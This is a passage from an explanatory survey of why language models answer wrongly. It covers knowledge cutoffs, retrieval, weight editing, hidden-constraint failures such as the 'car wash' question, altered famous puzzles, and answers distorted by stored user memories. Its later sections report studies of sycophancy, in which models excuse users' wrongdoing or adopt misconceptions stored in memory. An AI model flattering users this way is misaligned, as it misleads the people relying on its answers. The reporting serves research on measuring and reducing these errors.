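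| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 Apr 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 Feb 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | Jun 2026 | Mar–Jun 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mar 2026 | 2 Sep 2026 | Mar 2026 | Mar–Jun 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Jun 2026 | 7 Oct 2026 | Jun 2026 | Mar–Jul 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Feb 2025 | 15 Oct 2025 | Feb 2025 | Jul 2024–Apr 2025 |

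On these questions, no model's boundary comes before its stated cutoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol's comes four months after it. To check whether later questions were harder, Li and colleagues gave them to four older Qwen models, whose accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell more in the five newer models they used for comparison.

The date when a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market movements, June for individual industries, and August for economic policy. Google says Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge of some domains ends in January 2025, fourteen months before its general cutoff. A model could therefore know about a recent change in interest rates and still name last year's coach as a team's current one.

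A model's knowledge of a period before its cutoff can also be thin. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered only 37% of the questions about January 2025 and 27% of those about February. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' quarterly earnings per share, with no web access and no option to abstain, so every wrong answer was a specific, false number. For results published before the model's knowledge began to decline, 87% of its figures were close enough to count as correct, compared with 31% for results published afterwards.

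### When the model does not know today's date

The weights cannot contain today's date, so most products add it to the context. Without it, a model may treat the end of its training data as the present. Suppose someone asks in December 2026 how long the club's coach has been in the job. A model that answers as if it were December 2025 will say "about eighteen months", counting from B's appointment in June 2024. That would be wrong even if B had kept the job, because B would then have been coach for two and a half years.

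Supplying the date may not fully solve this. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as the present, both by asking them outright and by having them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" to see whether they preferred "was" or "will". In the second test, a model's implied current year is the one at which it switches from the past tense to the present or future. Across 13 base models, that year was on average ten months away from the end of the pretraining data.

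They then put a different year in the prompt. The models stated the new year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their grammar changed to match in only 1.7%. Most of these models were small, and the experiment did not test whether a mismatch leads to wrong facts. Still, a model that correctly gives the year as 2026 may keep writing about early 2026 as if it were in the future.

The same paper compares the training stages of OLMo 2, an open model trained first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, curated one. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the year implied by the model's grammar was 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second. When asked the year, the model gave a stable answer only after fine-tuning on example conversations.

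### Supplying the missing text

The strongest argument for this remedy is that C's name is not in the weights, so a larger model, a longer chain of thought or a better scoring rule can't produce it except by luck. Abstaining would avoid the error but leave the user without an answer. A single current page gives the model the name and the user a source to check. It can also correct a model that would otherwise have answered "A" or "D". The club only has to update its website once, and every model that reads the page will then have the new name.

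Retrieval works roughly as follows:

1. The model, or other software in the product, decides whether the question needs a search.
2. The model writes a query, such as "club head coach December 2026". If it has the wrong idea of the date, it may put the wrong year here.
3. A search engine ranks pages by the words they share with the query, by similarity of meaning, or by both. To compare meanings, software turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.
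4. Software copies the best passages into the context, often with their dates and addresses.
5. The model writes its answer with the question and the passages in front of it.

In the notation used earlier, the model now computes

$$P(w_i \mid x, d, w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the question and $d$ the retrieved text. The weights stay as they were, so the next conversation starts without C's name and needs another search.

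Each step can fail. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date, as with the one about lead, or may get incomplete results. Mohsin and colleagues add that space in the context is limited, so a poor ranking can exclude the relevant page. An outdated page can even lead the model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given the right one.

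### Error rates with search on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, compares the same models with and without web browsing on tests that call for long factual answers. The rates below are averages. The "off" columns come from OpenAI's chart for browsing disabled, and the "on" columns come from its chart for browsing enabled.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking, off | gpt-5-thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on |
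|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search removed about three quarters of the errors in the biographies, but far fewer of those in the answers about concepts. The table also gives some support to the rival explanation, since gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without the web than the older o3 made with it on all three tests. Most facts in such tests are not new, so search must have reduced confabulation as well as outdated answers.

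OpenAI's later reports are less useful for this comparison. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events. The grader was a language model that also used the web, so it could have missed errors that both models took from the same page. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that factual error rates fell by roughly 60% from one model to another, which doesn't show the effect of adding search.

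Questions about recent events test search more directly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put questions about American and Canadian news to chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points for GPT-5, the least affected, and by 46 for Grok 4. We would expect such drops if the answers were missing from the models' weights.

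*AusClinBench* (2026) is closer to the traveller's problem, because it tests knowledge of current Australian clinical policy, where old rules remain online. In July 2026, search raised all ten models' accuracy, to between 84% and 95%. They improved even on questions where the easiest rule to find was outdated or foreign, although *AusClinBench* had predicted that search would do harm there.

Search helped a much weaker model least with fast-changing facts, where it needed help most. *Search From the Start* (2026) used FreshQA, a set of questions sorted by how quickly their answers change, to test a model with 400 million parameters that had learned to search during pretraining. Without search, the model got 6% of all the questions right. With search, it got 35% right on unchanging facts, 18% on slowly changing ones, and only 9% on fast-changing ones. Leading models read documents far better,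 but the pattern suggests that finding and using a page is harder when several older versions contradict it.

### Retraining and editing the weights

Retraining can update many facts at once, including connected ones, such as that C coaches the club, B has left, and C's old club needs a replacement. Pęzik and colleagues explain that developers seldom do this between releases because training a large model again is impractical. Training an existing model only on new text can make it lose knowledge it already has, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A retrained model's knowledge also starts to go out of date at its new cutoff.

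Further training can also change how readily a model answers. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, a Mistral model declined nearly all questions about events of 2025. A version that another developer had trained further gave fully correct answers to 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. The researchers attribute these correct answers to lucky guesses or grading errors.

Knowledge editing changes a few weights to replace one stored fact. In its simplest form, it treats a layer of the network as a table $W$ that turns an input $k$, standing for "coach of the club", into an output $Wk$ that leads to B's name. To get an output $v$ that leads to C's name instead, we replace $W$ with

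$$W' = W + \frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The output stays the same for inputs that have nothing in common with $k$ but shifts a little for inputs that resemble it, so the edit can disturb related facts.

An edit is quick and does not require a search when a question is asked. But somebody has to know that the club has changed its coach and separately edit each fact that follows from the change. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that edits may not carry over even between two expressions of the same fact. Editing the year implied by a model's grammar brought it to within six years of the target but hardly changed the year the model gave when asked. Fine-tuning on text with shifted dates did little better, since the year implied by grammar matched the target in only one of eight models.

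## The view that models answer a more familiar question than the one asked

A question about a car wash spread on social media in February 2026. According to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. More recent information would not have prevented this mistake.

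Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, repeated the question more systematically for Opper, a company that sells access to models. Each of the 53 models had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 chose "drive". When Wunderlich ran every model ten more times, five chose it every time and 33 never did. The reasons given for the wrong answer, "walk", were mostly that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, only 71.5% chose driving.

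### An easier question in place of the real one

One explanation is that the models answered a more familiar question, whether it is better to walk or drive 50 metres. On this view, a prominent cue, such as a short distance or the wording of a well-known puzzle, largely decides the answer, and the fact that should decide it has too little influence even though it is in the question.

People also tend to replace a hard question with an easier one that comes to mind first, usually without noticing. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named this habit attribute substitution in 2002. For example, someone asked how satisfied they are with their life may report how they feel at the moment. In the car wash example, the model similarly answers "Is it far?" instead of "How will the car get there?", though it could arrive at that answer by a very different process.

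The best argument for this view is that the other explanations don't fit the car wash error well. Jo put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times, and it recommended walking every time. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected its answer in 19 of the 20 runs. The model therefore already had the information it needed about car washes, and a web search would have added nothing. The error also doesn't look like a guess about an unknown fact. The follow-up question was a heavy hint, as Jo acknowledges, but it couldn't have supplied knowledge the model lacked. In about a tenth of the failed runs across Jo's experiments, the answer included the fact that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking.

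### How distance changes the answer

If the short distance is what leads models to recommend walking, their preference should weaken as the distance grows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven models with public weights. (They are a different team from the one behind FinCutBench.) Public weights let researchers read off the probability of each word directly, without sampling any answers. At each distance $d$ they calculated a score:

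$$s(d)=\ln P(\text{Walk}\mid d)-\ln P(\text{Drive}\mid d)$$

A positive score favours walking. At a score of 2.2, for example, "Walk" is nine times as likely as "Drive".

The researchers used 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if it is near and drive if it is far. A model that treated the car's presence as decisive would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance, whatever it recommended for coffee. In all seven models, however, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve and was only lower:

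$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is roughly constant for each model and ranges from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. A short enough distance can therefore outweigh the need to bring the car. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | First tested distance where "Drive" wins for coffee | Same for the car wash |
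|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B still favours walking to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B favours driving at every distance, but its score also falls as the distance grows. It gets the answer right because it has little preference for walking, even for coffee ten metres away, so a small shift towards driving is enough. This makes its success fragile, and in Wunderlich's test, where it had to give a reason as well as a choice, it chose "drive" in only one run out of ten.

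The pattern was the same for filling a tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre. The hidden condition had a stronger effect in two other tests, one offering a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service and the other involving carrying a heavy purchase home. The curves again had similar shapes, but most models tested chose correctly at every price or distance.

These scores measure which answer a model favours when it writes "Walk" or "Drive" without writing any reasoning first. A model that reasons before answering might identify the problem. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so it cannot test the leading commercial models.

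### Errors where an object has to be present

Li and colleagues call the need to bring the car a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that decides the right answer. To see how often models miss such constraints, they wrote a 500-prompt test called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) and ran it on 14 models, including commercial ones. Its main part has 142 everyday questions in which a hidden constraint conflicts with a tempting cue, such as an option being the closest, quickest or cheapest, or a place having a name that sounds right.

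The models answered 84.2% of these questions correctly on average, so the car wash is harder than most questions of its kind. The errors were concentrated where an object has to be at the destination:

| Hidden constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | the car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or opening time matters | the shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The place doesn't offer the service | tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
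| The method can't do the job | carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition fails | driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Models differed widely on questions about presence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of them right, GPT-5.4 61% and Llama 4 Scout 29%.

HOB also supports the idea that the cue drives the errors. It includes three versions of 19 of its situations, with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, such as a car wash that is 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. The right answer was the same in all three versions, but average accuracy rose from 70% with the strong cue to 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

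Another part of HOB removes the constraint. For example, a person going to the car wash to pick up a gift card can leave the car at home. Average accuracy fell to 73.9% on these questions, even though they should be easier because the obvious answer is now correct. Some models apparently recommended driving whether or not the car was needed.

### Pairs of questions with opposite answers

That result suggests a problem with most tests of hidden constraints. A model may choose "drive" because it has taken the car into account, or because it leans towards the more cautious option on every question of this type. If a test includes only questions where the constraint applies, the model gets full marks either way. Wunderlich's test was of this kind, and so is *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers with a category modelled on the car wash.

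Wunderlich's records include an extreme example of a right answer for the wrong reason. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive", but the reason it gave was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reason but answered "walk" every time.

HOB's two versions differ in length by ten words on average, which is too much for a fair comparison. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, which has 100 situations, each in two closely matched versions. The hidden constraint applies in the active version, while a small edit in the removed version cancels it and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", which a person can carry.

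The researchers began with 141 candidate situations. Five people judged each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same situation. A situation qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and two auditors confirmed that nothing else had changed between versions. The researchers finalized the questions before showing them to any of the ten models. Each model answered every question seven times.

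Let $p_A$ be the share of answers that choose the cautious option in the active version, where it is right, and $p_R$ the share that choose it in the removed version, where it is wrong. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S=p_A-p_R$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "walk" scores 0 − 0 = 0.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option in every active question, so it would have made no errors on an ordinary test. It also chose that option in 18% of the removed questions, which gives a selectivity of 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters scored 0.87.

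| | Cautious option when right ($p_A$) | Cautious option when wrong ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

(The last column comes from unrounded shares.)

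All ten models made more errors by applying a constraint that was absent than by missing one that was present. Opus 4.6 ranks first on active questions alone but fourth on selectivity. Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters, but that comparison favours the humans a little, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions and left out situations people disagreed about.

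These results only partly fit the view that a cue such as a short distance decides the answer, because models often err in the other direction. They do support the broader claim that the deciding fact has too little influence. In 19 of the 100 situations, Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions, although the edit should have changed its answer.

Selectivity weights the two kinds of error equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving a lamp to its destination wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash without the car means it can't be washed. A person who just wants safe advice might therefore prefer Opus 4.6 to a model with a higher selectivity score. But the paired score is clearly the better measure of whether a model has taken the constraint into account.

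CORE-100 also confirms that questions about presence are the hardest. Averaged over the ten models, $p_A$ was 0.73 for these questions and at least 0.92 for every other kind. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time. Four of the ten models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got at least 96% of the presence questions right, though GPT-5.4 got only 47%. Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is therefore too sweeping.

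The same kind of error can affect grading. When GPT-5.4 graded answers from CORE-100 and was given a description of the constraint that applied in the active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed questions as wrong. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the model's response, all its grades were right.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Several smaller studies report that better instructions solve the car wash problem. In Jo's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, a scheme that job applicants use in interviews. It then recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs, up from none. When Jo instead supplied facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 runs. With the scheme, the user's details and some further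 background combined, it did so in all 20.

According to Jo, once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" becomes a likely continuation. The description of the task was mainly about the car in all 17 successful runs and about the person in the three failures.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up published in March, found that whether the remedy works depends on the other instructions in the prompt. With the scheme alone, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs. When Jo put the same scheme inside the 60-line instructions of an interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer instructions also told it to begin with specifics. In a separate manual test, one reply first recommended walking, then worked through the scheme, identified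 that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo concludes that the reasoning came too late to influence the opening answer. But the longer prompt differed in many other ways, so the order of the instructions may not be the only cause.

Neither of Jo's studies included a question in which the car could stay at home, so they can't show whether the scheme made the model more attentive or just more inclined to recommend driving. The record of the task descriptions suggests that the model became more attentive, but only a paired test could settle it.

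Li and colleagues ran such a test on four models with three similar prompts. They told the model to think step by step in one, to list the conditions for achieving the goal in another, and to break the goal into steps in the third. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model reliably raised selectivity, and the gain was small. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps added 0.04 to its score. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions hardly changed its accuracy on active questions, but made it choose the cautious option more often on removed ones, and its selectivity fell by 0.04.

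An overall score can hide such an effect, as it did for Llama 4 Scout. In HOB, listing conditions raised the share of the 500 prompts that the model answered correctly in all ten runs, from 51% to 58%. But on the questions with a hidden constraint, which listing conditions was meant to help with, the share fell from 67% to 57%. Better results on questions without a constraint outweighed the loss.

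These results don't refute Jo's. Three of the four models already chose correctly on more than 90% of active questions, so a prompt could improve their scores only slightly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a baseline score of zero on Jo's question. Li and colleagues also tried only one wording of each prompt. Still, their results show that a higher score on car wash questions alone is weak evidence of a fix. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report large gains from prompts that tell a model to check whether a request is possible, but they tested these prompts only on impossible requests, so the same caution applies.

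A simpler remedy is to state the constraint in the question. In CORE-100, adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length. It made little difference to models that rarely missed the constraint. However, the user has to think of the constraint first, and may then no longer need the model's advice.

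### Famous puzzles with one detail changed

Familiar wording can mislead a model in the same way that a short distance can. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) created "unpuzzles" by slightly editing 97 well-known puzzles so that each had an obvious answer.

One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to decide whether all of them can end up the same colour, and they can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.

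The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now every purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it adapted the remainder argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned the simple pairing.

All ten models did worse on the easy versions:

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
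| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% |

To check whether the models were simply bad at the easy problems, Malek and colleagues gave 64 of the unpuzzles a new story but kept the logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. Every model they tested did better on these versions than on the unpuzzles with the original wording. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. So part of the difficulty came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle. On 22 of the 97 unpuzzles, o1 wrongly gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle.

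Models still had this problem in June 2026. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without a chain of thought. Average accuracy was 96% on textbook probability exercises but 59% on 20 exercises designed to mislead intuition. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the misleading exercises, with 84%. When the researchers disguised well-known paradoxes without changing the mathematics, average accuracy fell by more than 20%.

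One of their exercises reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide something worthless. The player picks a door, the host opens another that doesn't hide the car, and the player does better by switching. In the new version, two doors hide sheep, and the player wants the one sheep that is very valuable. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens a door with the ordinary one.

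If the player has picked the valuable sheep (probability 1/3), the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one. If the player has picked the car (also 1/3), the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. If the player has picked the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it. The chance that the valuable sheep is behind the player's own door is therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/6}=\frac{2}{3}$$

and the player should stay. Several models recommended switching, as in the original.

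Models can also answer a plain question as if it were a riddle. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on questions that sound like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. Average accuracy was 85% on the riddles and 51% on the plain questions. Memorisation explains part of the high score on the riddles. Given the first 40% of a riddle's text, models could reproduce the rest almost word for word in up to 43% of cases, and the models that could do this more often also solved more riddles.

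### Easy questions at the end of 2026

The newest models rarely get a question wrong on the first try, even when it was chosen because earlier models got it wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture, following a formatting rule or tracking an object's position. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one try. On 136 of the same tasks, individual people with pen and paper got 91%.

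The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and its stricter score requires a model to answer all four correctly four times each. On that measure the five best models averaged 86%. The strictest requirement makes small error rates look large, because a single mistake in 16 answers counts as a failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets 97.8% right on one try, made its mistakes at random, it would pass only about 70% of the groups:

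$$0.978^{16}\approx 0.70$$

It actually passed 92%, because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from such questions and half from answers that varied between runs.

In 8% of the remaining wrong answers, or fewer than 1% of all responses, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the causes, and they partly reflect the choice of tasks, more than half of which include an image.

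More reasoning helps mainly on text tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. This fits Jo's finding that a model does better when it works through the task before committing to an answer.

A correct answer is still weak evidence of how a model will handle a slightly different question. When one of the 12 best models failed a question in a group of four, it usually answered the other three correctly on every run. The models also tended to fail the same versions. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and made few mistakes on the other three, although the researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic.

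## The view that models bend their answers to the person asking

In the car wash question and the altered puzzles, the misleading cue was in the question, but a cue can also come from what a product has stored about the user. Suppose a model answers a question correctly for a stranger but wrongly for a user whose stored notes contain a mistaken belief. The model could produce the right answer, and only the notes changed, so neither a lack of current information nor the wording of the question can explain the error. This is the best argument for a fourth explanation, that personal information in the context and a trained tendency to please shift the answer towards what the user would like to hear.

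### How information about the user reaches the model

Custom instructions are requests, such as "keep answers short", that a user writes once and the software adds to every conversation. User memory is a set of facts the product has collected from earlier chats, for example that the user is vegetarian. A longer summary of a person is usually called a profile. Some products also search old chats and copy in passages that resemble the new question.

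ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep memories about their users. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions people have extracted from these products suggest that the products usually place a fixed set of memories in the context at the start of each conversation. The model reads these memories along with the question, just as it reads retrieved pages. It should use the memory "has a peanut allergy" when it suggests a recipe and disregard "learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space" when someone asks about the wall, but nothing in the format distinguishes the two.

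The tendency to please probably comes from later training, since reinforcement learning from human feedback will reward agreement if people prefer it. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) adds that raters who know little about a subject are likely to favour answers that confirm what they already believe.

### When knowing the user makes an answer more correct

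The right answer to many questions depends on who is asking. A satay recipe that is fine for most people is dangerous for someone with a peanut allergy. An explanation that uses logarithms won't help a pupil who hasn't learned about them.

A user's location matters because models tend to assume a Western one. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on the United States and much worse on Ethiopia when the questions were in Amharic. It also reports that people in the Global South who ask about local matters often get answers based on Western assumptions. Telling a model the user's country can't supply knowledge it lacks, but can indicate which country's rules apply. This might have helped with the question about lead in factory workers' blood, where Llama 3.1 relied on American standards although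 a European limit was in force.

Current models are good at using such facts. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 100 test cases in which a good answer depends on the user's memories, and counted an answer as a failure if it used only some of the relevant memories. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% of the cases and Gemini 3 Pro 4%, while the older GPT-4o failed 53%.

A user's stored beliefs can also correct a model's answers. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, gave models memories of a user who held the right view on questions the models had first answered wrongly. The models then switched to the right answer on roughly 40% of science questions and more than 70% of moral ones. This is weaker support for personalisation than it seems, because a model that adopted every belief it read, right or wrong, would do even better on this test.

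### Factual questions with and without a user history

In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) define a personalisation error as a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly without the user's history. They built a test from 500 users' chat histories and 1,000 questions. Half of the questions require the history, and the other half are factual questions that have the same answer for everyone and require the model to combine several facts. They tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using four common methods of adding a history to the context.

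The models did badly on the factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B got only 17% of them right when its context included a summary of the user's history. Accuracy fell as Sun and colleagues included more of the history.

Their explanation concerns the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Adding a history $u$ to a question $x$ changes this state from $h(x)$ to $h(x,u)$, a shift of

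$$v_u = h(x,u)-h(x)$$

Suppose a model's hidden state had only two numbers, the first encoding the fact and the second the user's tastes. A shift of (0, 3) would change only the style of the answer, but a shift of (2, 3) would also change the fact. Sun and colleagues argue that real shifts change both, because models don't store facts and preferences in separate places. As evidence, they show that the history moved the hidden states further when the answer was wrong than when it was right. That isn't strong evidence, since a different answer will produce different hidden states whatever caused it.

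Their remedy works while the model is answering:

1. They find the layer where adding a history most changes the probability of the right answer.
2. At that layer, a small classifier estimates the risk $\hat{p}$ that the history is distorting a fact. They train it on cases where a history did harm and cases where it helped.
3. If the risk is above a threshold, software subtracts $v_u$, which restores the state the model would have had without the history.
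4. If the risk is lower, software nudges the state towards the average for factual answers or for personal ones, depending on whether $\hat{p}$ is above or below one half.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with a summarised history.

| Method | Personal questions right | Factual questions right |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 47% | 17% |
| Subtraction only (steps 1 to 3) | 38% | 81% |
| Subtraction and nudging (all four steps) | 46% | 75% |

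The full method recovers most of the lost accuracy and only slightly reduces performance on personal questions. Replacing the trained classifier with a random one removed the benefit, so the method depends on recognising which questions are at risk.

The 17% is probably not a typical error rate, because the test seems to favour questions the models could already answer. A model of this size would not normally get 81% of such questions right from its weights alone. The results show that a history can badly harm a model's answers, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. The remedy needs access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't apply it to ChatGPT or Claude.

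### Two weeks of real conversations

Most such tests use synthetic histories. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, instead recruited 38 American students, who used a chatbot for two weeks as they normally would and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, varying how much information about each student was in the context. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided in all ten cases that the poster had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

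| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a profile made from the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

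For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. The prompt with the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Long conversations with no information about the student also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, so some of the effect is not a response to the person. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference.

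By contrast, when two of the models explained government policies, the students found the explanations closer to their own views only if the model had correctly inferred those views.

Having a profile of the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic, although the model excused the user in 41% of answers without one. The study used a simple method to build profiles, and commercial products may build them better or worse.

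### How a correction gets lost

Bensal and colleagues tested newer models in March 2026 and found one reason memories can do more harm than the chats they come from. For each of 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas, they had language models write a short chat in which a user expresses a plausible misconception and an assistant responds. They then asked a model the original question in a new conversation, with either no context, the whole chat, or the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. The table shows the share of GPT-5.2's originally correct answers that changed to the user's mistaken one.

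| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The rates with no context presumably reflect chance differences between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the moral dilemmas rose similarly, from 1.6% with the whole chat to 40.2% with Mem0.

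The memory systems mostly extract what the user said. If the user claims that a medicine is harmless and the assistant explains that it isn't, the stored note may contain only the claim. Making the assistant more critical in the original chat therefore hardly helped with Mem0, where the rate on moral dilemmas went from 44% to 42%. The rate fell to 7% when the user had accepted the correction, because the user's words then included it.

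Bensal and colleagues tried three ways to reduce sycophancy in Mem0. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered the rate on moral dilemmas from 41% to 27%. Including the assistant's side of the chat lowered it to 20%, and replacing the extracted notes with a summary of both sides lowered it to 13%. The last two also slightly improved scores on a test of remembering facts from long conversations, so in this experiment reducing sycophancy did not require worsening memory. But the summaries could not handle facts that change later, and would probably get worse as a user's history grew.

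The effect on factual questions was only two or three points for GPT-5.2. It was much larger for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where accuracy fell from 74% without memory to between 56% and 63% across seven memory systems.

### Memories that should not affect the answer

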